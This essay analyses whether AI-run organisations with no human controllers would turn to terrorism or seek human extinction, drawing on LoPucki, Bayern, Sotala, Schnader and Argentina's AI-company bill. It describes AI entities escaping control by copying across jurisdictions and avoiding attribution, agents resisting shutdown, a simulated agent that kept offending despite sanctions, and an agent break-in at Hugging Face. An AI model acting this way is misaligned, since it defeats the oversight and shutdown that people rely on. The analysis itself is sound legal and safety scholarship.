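# Terrorism by autonomous AI organisations, and which groups might seek human extinction

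## What is meant by an organisation without human controllers and by seeking extinction

An autonomous AI organisation is a company or other body that is run by a computer program and that no person can direct or stop. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an organisation would turn to terrorism. The risk of death, prison and losing everyone they know holds back many people who plan a coup or a bombing. Some writers conclude that a program would attempt attacks that people are afraid to carry out, because it cannot be imprisoned and has no friends to lose. Others think that removing people from the organisation makes little difference.

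Most violent groups want something from living people, such as territory or a change of government. A few people have wanted everyone dead, but so far they have lacked the means. Which beliefs could lead someone to want this, and whether AI could supply the means, are largely separate questions from whether the threat of prison could deter a program. The questions overlap when a person who wants everyone dead gives that goal to a program and then gives up control of it.

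### How a program can act through a company

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps itself, using software, money or other people's services. A system that writes to landlords, compares their answers and pays the deposit on a flat is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists flats to rent is barely one. The law treats a program as property, so an agent cannot own the money it spends or bind anyone to a contract.

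*Algorithmic Entities*, by the law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018), defines a legal entity as anyone or anything that the law recognises as a legal actor. This includes human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies, but not ships, animals or trees. Entities can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. LoPucki calls an entity controlled by a program an algorithmic entity. The program can exercise all of the entity's rights without having any of its own.

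LoPucki borrows an example from another law professor, Shawn Bayern, of a program that runs a chain of vending machines. The program hires a person to install and fill the machines, checks that the work is done and sends the money. It buys this labour just as it buys disk space. The company matters most when the program has to deal with respectable people. LoPucki writes that a program that extorted a ransom could perhaps receive the payment on its own, but it could not then lease a building, open a bank account or go to court. A company would give it the identity it needs to do those things.

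Under LoPucki's strict test, an entity has no human controllers only if a program makes its decisions without human participation and whoever wrote the program has lost the ability to modify it. The initiator, who sets the entity's goals and launches it, has no say after the launch. A charity with no shareholders or members may look ownerless, but it fails the test because a board of people runs it, which makes it self-governing but not algorithmic. An algorithmic entity could hire staff to meet its customers and appear in court on its behalf and still pass, because they would work for it without controlling it. The police could still arrest these staff.

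The program does not have to be clever, either. LoPucki thought a simple one, on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, might run a vending business for years, until conditions changed in a way it could not handle. Adaptability was expensive in 2018. LoPucki suggested that IBM's Watson might be adaptable, but a machine able to run a copy would have cost $500,000 to $1 million. Anyone can now rent a far more capable system by the month.

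Whether existing law already permits such entities is disputed. LoPucki holds that programs can lawfully have sole control of a large majority of entity types in most countries. But LoPucki also cites a lawyer, Matthew Scherer, who argues that a company with no members can exist only briefly under two of the relevant American statutes.

In May 2026, the government of Argentina's President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to create what The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes as a non-human corporation. AI agents or robots would run the company, which could sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholders. Even the most autonomous format would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Ybarra (2026)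 reported in *Senado* that a Senate committee took up the bill again in August. It had not become law by late September, when experts were warning that it would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

The debate over the bill has tended to conflate who is liable for an organisation with who can stop it. A promoter who is liable for a company's debts may have no power to halt the program that runs it. Milei's defence, in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), is mostly about liability. He argues that legal personhood gives an organisation a net worth, which people it has cheated can claim against. He was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. Both men could be right. A company with money but no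 human controller would satisfy Milei's condition and LoPucki's definition.

### Tools, remote control and release

Discussions of "AI terrorism" slide easily between three situations, and an argument that holds for one of them often fails for the others.

The most common case is a group that uses AI as a tool. The group chooses its enemies and targets, and the AI does tasks such as translating a pamphlet or sifting data. Without the AI, the group would still exist but would be less efficient. Most of the literature is about such groups. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a concept note for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, devotes four of its five headings to what terrorists, or the states that sponsor them, might do with AI.

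People may also direct a machine, such as a drone, from a safe distance. By 2023, at least 65 violent non-state groups could deploy drones, according to a count that Cook and colleagues cite. A drone operator runs much less risk than a gunman, but still picks the target and can call off the attack, and a government that finds the operator has someone to punish.

Releasing an autonomous organisation is different in kind from operating a drone, because after the launch nobody directs the organisation or can recall it. It continues even if the person who launched it dies, goes to prison or regrets the launch. Research on how people behave when they feel safe applies directly to the drone operator, but only by analogy to the released program, because a program feels neither safe nor afraid.

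Cook and colleagues' last heading is AI "as an Independent Entity", which they link to systems that rival or exceed human intelligence. They wrote in October 2024 that no such systems existed. Tying independence to intelligence seems a mistake, at least here, because LoPucki's vending-machine program would be independent but not very intelligent. An organisation is uncontrolled if no person can change or stop the program, however intelligent the program is.

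Humans can also lose control gradually. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2016) describes an AI that stays formally confined but ends up in charge. Its advice has been good for years, and officials who follow it cannot be blamed if things go wrong, so eventually nobody overrules it. Sotala notes that some missile-defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan. Such people formally have control but might not stop an attack, and a definition based only on formal power would not account for this.

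An essay by the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson discusses a concept similar to LoPucki's, the "untethered" agent. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) defines an agent as untethered when there is "no meaningful or actionable way" to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. People "can and do set agents free, on purpose", according to the post. Other agents become untethered because their owner dies or disappears, or because one agent starts another in a chain so long that nobody can trace the last one to the person who made the first.

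Untethered agents overlap only partly with LoPucki's algorithmic entities. An agent that belongs to a shell company may be untethered even though someone the police cannot find secretly gives it orders every day. Conversely, a person might launch an algorithmic entity publicly, under their own name, and be unable to call it back, so finding that person would not help the police stop it. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fits neither case. OpenAI had both made and deployed the model, as Marginal Revolution points out, so there was little doubt about where to look for the people responsible.

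### Terrorism without an audience

Terrorism has many definitions, but most share a core. Cook and colleagues define it as the unlawful use or threat of violence, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, in pursuit of political, ideological, religious or other objectives. They add that terrorist acts aim to create fear and send a message to audiences beyond the immediate victims. Someone who bombs a market, for example, kills the people nearby in order to influence everyone who hears the news and the government that has to respond.

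Killing every human being does not fit well with the idea of terrorism as violence meant to frighten or persuade, because nobody would be left to influence, even if the motive were entirely ideological. The two can still overlap, since a threat to kill everyone has an audience, as does a failed attempt. But a group that sincerely wants extinction has no demand that a government could meet and no public whose sympathy it might lose, and much of what scholars know about terrorists concerns groups that have both.

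Many writers describe people who intend every human being to die as omnicidal rather than terrorist. "Extinction-seeking" is a plainer term for the same intention. "Existential terrorism" is a wider term that covers violence by non-state actors that might end humanity or collapse civilisation worldwide, whether or not they intend it to. How likely such an outcome is remains contested.

The definition is also hard to apply when the attacker is a program. Cook and colleagues accept that AI could itself become a "source of terror", though not necessarily an ideologically motivated one. Suppose a company run by a program has people killed because they stand in the way of its profits. The killings would terrify the public, but that would not be their purpose. If the person who launched the company had told it to spread fear for a cause, the case would look much more like ordinary terrorism, because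 the ideology would come from a person, even though that person was no longer involved.

### Four aims that are easily confused

Wanting to do enormous harm is not the same as wanting extinction. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, studies what Torres calls agential risks, which arise when people willing to destroy the world gain the technology to do it. Earlier work had sorted such people by who they were and what moved them. Torres sorts them by what they are trying to bring about, and finds four possible goals:

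- killing a large part of the human population;
- destroying civilisation;
- setting off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war;
- causing human extinction.

In Torres's account, a group's aims are almost independent of its motives. Knowing that a group is religious, or that it acts in the name of nature, is not enough to tell which of the four aims it has. One person could hold several of these aims, but many of the people in question have only one as their ultimate goal, and achieving the others may not serve that goal or may even work against it.

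A group that wants to bring down industrial civilisation so that people can live as hunter-gatherers again needs some people to survive. Extinction would defeat its purpose, so it would have a reason to stop if it came to believe that its plan might kill everyone. A group seeking extinction would have a reason to avoid such a collapse, because it would leave scattered survivors and probably destroy the technology that might have been used to kill them. The two groups could share much of their rhetoric and still be enemies in practice. Counting both as people who "want to end the world" overstates the number who want extinction.

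Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts with a hypothetical global catastrophe and considers who would be most responsible for it, whether or not they wanted it. Torres thinks the two approaches belong together, and that seems right for the general study of catastrophe. But who might *seek* extinction depends on intention, so the four aims are a more useful guide to that question.

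### Why anyone would set an AI free

Sotala pointed out in 2016 that the makers of a dangerous AI might release it voluntarily, whereas much of the early debate had assumed that they would try to confine it and that it would try to escape. He gave four kinds of reason. First, a firm that lets an AI run its business may beat a firm that does not, and companies accept large risks for that sort of advantage. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 through a fault in its software. Second, some people might think confinement wrong, perhaps because they saw the AI as something like their child. Third, others might be confident that the system was harmless, either because it was too weak to matter or because they believed they had given it good values. Fourth, a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might free even a dangerous AI on the slim chance that it would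 save them.

That list did not include terrorism, but Sotala's longer treatment, the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), does. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala's summary from early 2018, lists "criminal or terrorist reasons" second of five, after economic ones. The creators might even put the AI in control of a major corporation and let it use the company's resources as it liked. This is very nearly LoPucki's algorithmic entity, though Sotala writes about AI safety and LoPucki about company law. LoPucki's list of motives for launching such an entity, also published in 2018, begins with terrorism and mentions that an initiator could program an entity for genocide. The other motives are private benefit, the wish to leave a mark on the world, curiosity and the avoidance of legal liability.

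Voluntary release links the questions of deterrence and extinction. Worries about AI and extinction usually concern a system that acquires a harmful goal by accident, but in voluntary release a person supplies the goal. Sotala adds that the AI would need only enough skill in some crucial field, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people, and that a system well short of world domination could still cause a catastrophe, which Sotala defines as ten million deaths or more. Ten million deaths would be roughly one person in eight hundred, so they would fall short of even the first of Torres's aims, and far short of the fourth.

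A terrorist who could keep control of an AI would normally prefer to, since an AI released without controllers may misinterpret its goal or pursue it in ways that ruin the cause. Giving up control makes most sense for someone who expects to be caught or killed before the work is finished. Anyone who wants every human dead, themselves included, is always in that position, because the last part of the plan would have to proceed without human controllers.

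## The case that an organisation without human controllers cannot be deterred

LoPucki predicts that algorithmic entities will prosper first and most in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because that is where they have a comparative advantage over people. People already do well at legal work such as renting out bicycles or storing data, but human criminals work hard to stay out of prison and turn down jobs that are likely to get them killed. An algorithmic entity would be "harder to catch and impossible to punish", and it would have no reason to recoil from violence.

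Governments rely heavily on deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an act by threatening the actor with a loss afterwards. Nobody can jail a company, but this rarely matters because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, identifiable people are ultimately legally responsible for what it does. An algorithmic entity has no such people in charge. Putting the program itself on trial would not help much. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which argues against holding AI agents criminally responsible, finds it unclear what punishment would mean for something without a body.

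### Why someone would launch one

Terrorism is the most direct of LoPucki's five motives for launching an algorithmic entity. An initiator could program the entity to raise money for terrorists or to carry out attacks itself. Someone seeking private benefit might have it pay them an income, harass their opponents or manipulate share prices. A rich person who wanted lasting influence could leave it a fortune. They might do this to support a good cause, since charities often fail to follow their donors' instructions, or to promote their racial prejudices after death. Others might launch one out of curiosity, as some people have released computer viruses that earned them nothing.

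Of the possible motives, avoiding liability could most easily lead to violence nobody had planned. An initiator might set a general goal, such as maximising financial return, and leave the methods to the program. If the program later ordered a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the initiator had intended it and have to bring a lesser charge of launching the program recklessly. Legal scholars call this the "accountability gap". In September 2026, Milei promised AI companies "limited liability" during a visit to New York, according to the Chilean news site El Mostrador. Limited liability normally protects a company's owners from its debts, not from prison, so it would help an initiator more against lawsuits for damages than against prosecution.

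LoPucki thinks these motives together make it certain that people will launch such entities once the hardware and software exist. That seems right for curiosity and private gain, since a few enthusiasts would be enough. The claim is less convincing for terrorism, because most terrorists would rather stay in control of their weapons.

### What the absence of a human adds

Shawn Bayern saw few dangers in letting programs run companies, because a program could already do much the same with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that even a bad collaborator provides some restraint, and that without one the company could be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy.

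A program might predict exactly how an attack would harm people without that affecting its decisions, unless someone had given it something that worked like sympathy. Almost any human controller, however lax, would refuse to do some things. In LoPucki's view, the only limits on entities without human controllers would be those that the least restrictive creator chose to impose, so careful developers would be no protection against one who was careless or malicious.

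According to this argument, human controllers put their lives at risk when they decide to attempt a coup, bomb a restaurant or send an armed group to attack a shopping centre. An algorithmic entity that made the same decisions would risk "nothing but the resources" it spent on planning and carrying them out. A government can threaten to imprison a human controller, and if the plan is legal but abhorrent, friends, relatives and colleagues can make the controller's life miserable. Neither kind of pressure is possible when a program is in control, because there is no person to apply it to.

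Outsiders could deter such an entity from using a particular means, which LoPucki does not deny, but they could not deter it from pursuing its goal. Suppose a program's goal is profit, and it could make money by having a competitor's warehouse burned down. If the police would probably trace the fire and freeze the company's accounts, the program would do better to cut its prices than to commit arson. But if the initiator had made destruction the goal, the same threat would at most change the method or the date. People can tire of a cause or give it up for the sake of their children, but a program would give up its goal only if something in its design allowed it to.

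Such an entity would also protect itself only so far as this served its goal. LoPucki cites an example from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in which a machine built to maximise widget production might do best to commission a widget factory and then destroy itself. Threatening to destroy such a machine would not deter it, because its plan already included destroying itself.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) provides a small example of an agent that punishment did not deter. The paper describes a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions for them. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one of the studies and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more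 conflict rather than as a drawback, so the sanctions may have served its goal.

This was mostly the work of one agent instructed to make trouble, so it is weak evidence of how AI agents in general respond to punishment. But an initiator with terrorist aims would give a program much the same instructions. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts and regulators can still control the organisations that run agents. They could not do this with an algorithmic entity, because nobody runs it.

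### The calculation behind an attack

LoPucki gives no formula, but some simple arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that an organisation attempts an attack only if

pV − c − qL > 0

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to the organisation, c is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of capture and L is the loss that its controllers suffer if they are caught.

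Suppose p = 0.3, V = 100, c = 10, q = 0.5 and L = 60. The organisation expects to gain 30 from an attack, spend 10 on it and lose 30 to punishment. The net result is −10, so it does not attack. If the human controllers are removed, L falls to 0 and the net result rises to +20, so it attacks. This happens even if the program is no cleverer, better armed or harder to catch than the people it replaced.

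The numbers are invented for illustration. With human controllers, this organisation would attack only if its chance of success were above 40%, but without them it would attack at anything above 10%. The additional attacks would therefore have between a 10% and 40% chance of success, and most would fail. Failed attacks can still kill people, and an organisation that did not mind failing could keep trying until its money ran out.

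Setting L to zero does not give an organisation a reason to attack anyone. A vending-machine company gains nothing from bombing a restaurant, so V is zero and the attack would only waste 10. V is above zero only if the initiator makes violence the organisation's goal or if violence helps it achieve some other goal.

The cost might also rise above 10. If the entity hired people to carry out the attack, those people could still be shot or imprisoned, and they would want to be paid for the risk. Their wages would replace part of the loss that the controllers no longer bear. In this example, the attack stops being worthwhile once the cost reaches 30. A group whose members kill for a cause does not have to pay them for the risk.

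Governments can also use deterrence by denial, which means preventing an act by making it likely to fail. This changes p and c, and it doesn't depend on anyone being afraid. If better locks and guards cut the chance of success from 30% to 5%, the attack is no longer worth attempting even when L is zero. But the threat of prison was enough to deter the human-run organisation without any extra security.

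### Whether a program has anything to lose

The weakest point in the calculation is the assumption that L falls to zero. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize any assets an entity keeps within its borders, which leaves the entity subject to that government's rules in practice. If capture meant losing assets worth 30 to the entity's goal, the result would fall from +20 to +5. With a loss of 40 it would be zero, and with a larger loss the entity would be deterred, as a person would be.

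Some writers would give AIs something to lose so that they can be deterred. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Salib and Goldstein's game-theory argument that sanctions could deter AIs with property rights, as they deter people and corporations. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that penalties work on people because they cause fear and pain, which AI agents do not feel. It answers that an agent is goal-oriented in the sense that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs, whether or not it feels anything. On that view, a fine can work on a program by making its goal harder to reach.

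This is a good reply for a program that needs its money, and it fits LoPucki's distinction, since the threat of losing assets can steer an entity from one means to another. But the threat works only if the program's designer has made it respond to such losses. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes two other law professors, Lemley and Casey, who hold that sanctions will deter robots only if someone has modified their algorithms to count sanctions as a cost. Someone who launches an entity for terrorism has no good reason to do that, unlike a firm that sells delivery robots.

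Making programs care about punishment could also backfire. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Agents designed to value their own money could have conflicts of interest with the people they worked for. Agents that valued their freedom might resist being switched off, and switching them off is one of the main ways to stop them when they misbehave.

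The threat of confiscation would also fail to deter a program that had no further use for its assets. If one attack would complete its goal, the program would lose nothing by sacrificing everything it owned. The threat would therefore work less well on entities whose initiators had wanted a single catastrophe than on those that needed to operate for years.

Other sanctions do not rely on the program's goals. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists disabling agents, removing them from a register, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them, though it warns that such sanctions are difficult to design. Destroying a program stops it even if its goals never change, but only if every copy is destroyed.

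### Ten copies in ten jurisdictions

When LoPucki was writing, registering a company could cost as little as $70, and some places would do it within an hour. A program that works entirely online can be copied almost as easily. Copies of an entity in three jurisdictions are separate legal persons, so a court that seizes the assets of one does not affect the others.

A human-run organisation cannot multiply in this way. It must either find more people to run the copies or put the same person in charge of all of them. Finding people is slow and risky because they differ and are hard to assess, and if one person runs every copy, a court may treat them all as one organisation. Copies of a program also share the same code, so each could predict what the others would do and cooperate with them without any agreement. Human conspirators have to meet and trust each other, and any of them might go to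 the police.

LoPucki also describes copying as a hedge. If ten jurisdictions were each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities, and an entity had a copy in all ten, an average of one copy would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that every jurisdiction adopts the ban is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%.

But governments do not make such decisions independently. If all ten were negotiating a single treaty and would either all sign or all refuse, the chance that any copy would survive would be only 10%. The average number of surviving copies would still be one, because all ten copies would survive in the one case out of ten where the treaty failed.

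Competition between governments, however, makes a universal ban less likely. Selling company registrations is profitable, and each ban makes the business more valuable to the remaining jurisdictions. LoPucki notes that fees and taxes from registered companies provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenues in the mid-2000s. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten jurisdictions would always refuse the ban to keep this income, so the entity would be certain to survive somewhere even if each jurisdiction were 90% likely to adopt the ban.

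Argentina has behaved a little like the holdout. According to The Next Web, its government hoped to attract AI ventures that would rather avoid regulators, while most other governments were tightening their rules. But Argentina also shows that such governments can respond to pressure. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after several weeks of objections, the government decided to change its company-law bill, mainly the part on automated companies.

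An entity that survived a ban might still be unable to attack. If it had lost nine of its ten companies, it would also have lost any money and contracts they held. But a ban removes only the companies, and a program might keep running without one. Officials would also need to know which companies had no human controller, and in 2018 few company registers contained that information.

### Attacks that nobody can trace to a person

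The law scholar Jonathan Schnader reached a similar conclusion from the problem of attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack. In *Mal-Who?*, Schnader (2019) imagines a program that exists only in cyberspace, spread over many computers, with no human directing it after its release. Schnader draws on LoPucki and quotes the passage about entities that need not fear death or capture, so this is not independent confirmation. But the argument reaches the same result in a different way, because it reduces q, the chance that anyone catches the people behind the attack, whereas LoPucki's removes the loss L from the calculation.

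That second route matters for organisations that still have leaders. In the example with L = 60, the leaders would suffer just as much if caught. But if releasing a program cut the chance of capture from 50% to 5%, the result would be +17, almost as high as with no human controllers. A state or a militant group could get most of the benefit while remaining a human organisation.

Schnader distinguishes technical attribution (finding the attacker's identity or location) from legal attribution (assigning responsibility to a state or other actor). Legal attribution depends on technical evidence, which is already hard to get because tracing an attack to a computer does not show who was using it. When people direct an attack as it unfolds, investigators may be able to follow their communications, but a program that needs no further orders would leave no such communications. Even if experts recovered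 some of its code, they might not be able to tell who had released the program or why.

International law sets a high standard for holding a state responsible for the acts of an armed group. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice asked whether the state had effective control over the group's acts. A stricter test asks whether the group depended on the state so completely that it was in effect one of the state's organs. Schnader reports a group of experts' view that a state could supply the tools for a cyber operation, identify the targets and choose the date without necessarily having effective control. Schnader argues that an autonomous program would always fail the effective control test, partly because it is not a person, a group or any other legal entity.

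This seems to overstate the legal difficulty. The control tests decide when a state is responsible for what outsiders do. If a state's own officials released the program, the release would be an act of the state, just as firing a missile would be. It would be hard to prove that they had released it. But investigators also use circumstantial evidence such as motive, as Schnader acknowledges, and they would soon work out who was behind a program whose attacks consistently helped one government.

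Terrorists often want people to know who attacked them. An untraceable attack frightens the public, but people won't know what to concede unless the group claims the attack, and a claim gives the police a lead. Untraceability would be more useful to a state that wanted to deny involvement, or to someone who wanted everyone dead and had no demands.

LoPucki and Schnader also describe entities with different weaknesses. A company can lease a building and hire staff, but it has a name, a bank account and property that a court can seize. A program that exists only in cyberspace has nothing to seize, but it also lacks the legal identity that LoPucki thinks a program needs to build up and use wealth. An entity would have to expose more as it gained more from ordinary commerce. A program might try to avoid this exposure by running companies from a hidden location, but courts could still seize the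 companies.

Schnader admitted in 2019 that machine learning was far from what a program would need to exist entirely without human handlers, but presented the threat as one to prepare for. The article proposed a compulsory register of AI systems, a requirement that experts be able to explain how such systems work, and a human or corporate overseer for any AI with legal personality. Schnader conceded that people who built a program for attacks would probably not register it. For such programs, the article proposed a version of universal jurisdiction, the doctrine that once allowed any country to prosecute pirates. Any state could destroy an unregistered program that nobody could trace to an owner, as long as the state used cyber methods and did not physically destroy computers in another country.

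## The case that removing human controllers changes little

Shawn Bayern devised the legal technique that prompted LoPucki's warning, but does not share the alarm. Bayern (2014) proposed that software that already runs by itself could act through a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. An LLC is an American type of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. The founder would adopt an agreement under which the company does whatever the program decides, transfer the program to the company and then resign.

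In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern described one reaction to this idea as "honest horror" and put off discussing the dangers. Bayern was more direct in the book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), calling the technique "unlikely to be intractable or dangerous" and joking that a malicious AI is unlikely to take over the world by buying houses. Bayern is mainly interested in contracts and property, so a sceptic has to extend the argument to cover terrorism.

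### One willing person

In Bayern's account, the human collaborator who LoPucki thought would provide some restraint need not do much. Bayern writes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that "it would take only one cooperating human being", who could own an ordinary one-member company and let the program run it. According to his *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), a robot could do a great deal if a passive owner consented, or even merely failed to object.

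LoPucki compares an algorithmic entity with a company whose controller knows what the company is doing, has some conscience and fears prison, while Bayern compares it with a company whose owner signed a form and then left a program to run it. An owner who never looks at the program's plans will not veto a bombing, so removing that owner makes the company no more ruthless.

Ordinary companies also do things that no person has decided. Bayern (2021), in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’*, mentions a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. Possibly nobody, including the colleague, knew the amount, but the rise was still legally binding. If human control is a matter of degree, a company that loses its last nominal controller may hardly change.

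However, Bayern concedes that an arrangement with a single founder is "fragile because it depends on the Founder's ongoing cooperation", since the founder could normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time. This helps LoPucki's case because it gives the police leverage. A passive owner may do nothing to prevent the first attack, but once the police find the owner, they can threaten prison unless the owner shuts the company down. An owner who expects this threat also has a reason to pay attention earlier.

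Bayern addresses the fragility by keeping the human members but making them powerless. In one example, a company pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and its rules require 990 of them to agree to any change. It pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything, so no change can pass and the members cannot control the company. The example supports Bayern's claim that removing the members makes little difference, but it also supports LoPucki's view that the danger depends on whether anyone can stop the program. A law that only required every company to have a human member would satisfy neither of them.

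### Whether the law allows a company with no members

Matthew Scherer objects in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that American law does not allow such companies to last. The model law on which more than twenty states base their LLC rules dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York's limit is 180 days unless the operating agreement sets another period. According to Bayern, who answered the paper at length, Scherer argues that New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons" rules out a permanently memberless one, and that courts would reject the result as absurd.

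Bayern replies that the 90-day limit is only a default, which the operating agreement can change, and that a definition cannot override the rules that follow it. Virginia allows an LLC to begin without members. Dissolution would not end a company at once, because settling its affairs can take years. Bayern also doubts that anyone would bring a case. If a company run by a robot bought a house for $350,000 and the neighbours found out eight months later, they might dislike it, but it is hard to say what legal wrong they would have suffered.

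LoPucki partly agrees with Scherer and calls Bayern's reading of both statutes questionable, but thinks the dispute hardly matters. If the law requires a company to have a member, two companies can each be the other's only member, and the same program can run both. Bayern quotes Scherer as saying that nothing in the law would "obviously prevent or even discourage" this arrangement.

Corporations looked safer because their boards normally consist of humans. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that the law requires human managers for corporations but not for other kinds of firm, and recommends keeping that difference. LoPucki tested the rule by registering a Delaware corporation whose founding document said an LLC would manage it instead of a board. Delaware accepted the registration, but an official's acceptance of paperwork is weaker evidence that the arrangement is legal than a court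 ruling would be.

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several American states had recently changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code, a move in Bayern's direction. Bayern points out that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company. A company that does not hire a lawyer to answer a lawsuit could lose by default.

Even if Scherer is right, the legal limits would restrain honest businesses more than terrorists. Operating agreements are private, so a court would first have to learn that a company had no members, and someone planning a massacre would be willing to lie about that. Ninety days might also be long enough for an attack. Scherer's reading would make it harder for an entity to accumulate wealth by trading openly for decades, which matters for LoPucki's wider argument but much less for a single bombing.

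### The initiator can still go to prison

A person still has to launch the program, and the threat of prison can deter that person, though only before the launch. In the earlier example, an organisation with no human controllers had an expected gain of 20 from an attack. An expected loss of 20 for the person launching it would cancel that gain and remove the reason to launch. Prison was a loss of 60 for the human controllers, so a one-in-three chance of catching the person who launches the program would be enough.

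But this calculation covers only one attack, and an uncontrolled program may continue after the police arrest its initiator. They can imprison the initiator only once, so if the initiator expects four attacks, each worth 20, the total of 80 exceeds the loss of 60 even if capture is certain. By contrast, arresting the leaders of a human group may end its campaign.

The accountability gap could also make prosecution difficult. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) traces the gap to crimes that require both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind, because one person may not meet both requirements when a program carries out the act. But the gap seems more serious for people who start a program carelessly than for terrorists. Someone who told a program to bomb restaurants plainly intended the bombing, though a prosecutor would still have to find that person and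 prove what they told it to do.

The initiator of an AI organisation might stay anonymous by hiding behind a company, but the leaders of a human-run group can do the same. In 2018, according to LoPucki, most American states sold companies without asking who owned them, so they had no names to give the police. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* imagines an AI organisation that commits insider trading while the authorities cannot identify its human owners. Releasing a program gives the initiator an advantage over human-run groups only if it makes the initiator harder to find, as Schnader thought it would.

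Finding an AI system's owner may not help much in stopping it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that property law depends on tracing things to their owners and can assign abandoned property to a new owner. AI systems that copy and govern themselves complicate this. A court might assign an abandoned system to a new owner, but that owner might be no better able to stop it than the previous one.

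The sceptics' argument is harder to make when the initiator is dead. Bayern compares an algorithmic charity to a trust, a set of instructions that people carry out after the donor's death. The comparison works for scholarships but not for violence. Trustees told to pay for a massacre could refuse or go to the police, and replacing them with a program would remove that safeguard. LoPucki expects some people to use algorithmic entities for causes that the inheritance system would not tolerate.

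Other initiators may be alive and easy to find but indifferent to punishment, like a suicide attacker. Sceptics can reasonably reply that such people were never deterred. A program might let them do more damage, or continue it after they die, but it would not remove any fear that had been holding them back. LoPucki's argument about deterrence depends most on initiators who fear prison and believe that releasing a program will keep them out of it.

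### People hired for physical work can inform

An AI organisation that has to hire people for a physical attack would have to pay them extra, and the police could still offer them a deal. Members of a militant group often share a cause and know each other, but a stranger working for money has little reason to stay loyal if the reward for informing is larger.

Suppose each hired person is 10% likely to inform, independently of the others, and a single informer would ruin the attack. With five people, the chance that nobody informs is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In the earlier example, this would cut the chance of success from 30% to about 18% and the expected gain from 20 to about 8. With eleven people, the attack would no longer be worth attempting. The figures are invented, but they show how relying on hired people could deter an attack even when the organisation has no leader to punish.

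The main reply is that people already commit crimes for strangers. LoPucki mentions a commentator's suggestion that an autonomous company might broker assassinations. Its customers and killers would presumably accept the risk for money or revenge. Some helpers might have nothing to report because they would not know what their work was for. An informer would also help the police less than one inside a human group, because the informer could expose a single plot but not identify a leader whose arrest would end the campaign.

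Whether this reply is enough depends on how many people an attack needs. A program that had to hire eleven strangers would be worse off than many human groups, but one that could attack entirely through computers would need nobody. LoPucki observes that a program without a company could shut down computer systems or steal confidential information, and neither necessarily requires anyone to visit the target.

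### Nobody can promise that the attacks will stop

Much political violence is a form of bargaining. A group might bomb railway stations to make a government release prisoners. Even if the government knows who planted the bombs and what they want, it has little reason to give way unless it believes that the bombing will then stop. A group's leader can claim the attacks, negotiate and order a ceasefire. Someone who launches an uncontrolled AI entity can publish a demand but cannot order the entity to stop, so a concession might achieve nothing.

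Bayern's work suggests an answer, although it was not written about terrorism. Bayern argues that people might give up control of a program partly to make a promise more believable. For example, a publisher might let an independent program license its books so that authors could trust the publisher not to interfere. Similarly, a program with fixed instructions to stop once the prisoners were free might do so more reliably than a leader who could demand more.

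This would work only if the government could check the program's instructions, confirm that the same program was carrying out the attacks, and rule out other copies with different orders. A publisher can let auditors examine its software, but a terrorist organisation that allowed an inspection would risk giving the police evidence against it. The objection therefore seems sound for campaigns that depend on a negotiated concession, but it barely applies to violence for revenge or profit, and it does not apply to an attempt to kill everyone.

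The objection poses a problem for LoPucki's example of a coup. Somebody has to govern afterwards, and soldiers and officials need to know whom to obey. A human ruler waiting to take office would have a great deal to lose if the coup failed, even if a program had planned it. Without such a ruler, the program would have to persuade or force people to obey it directly, which is much harder than planting a bomb.

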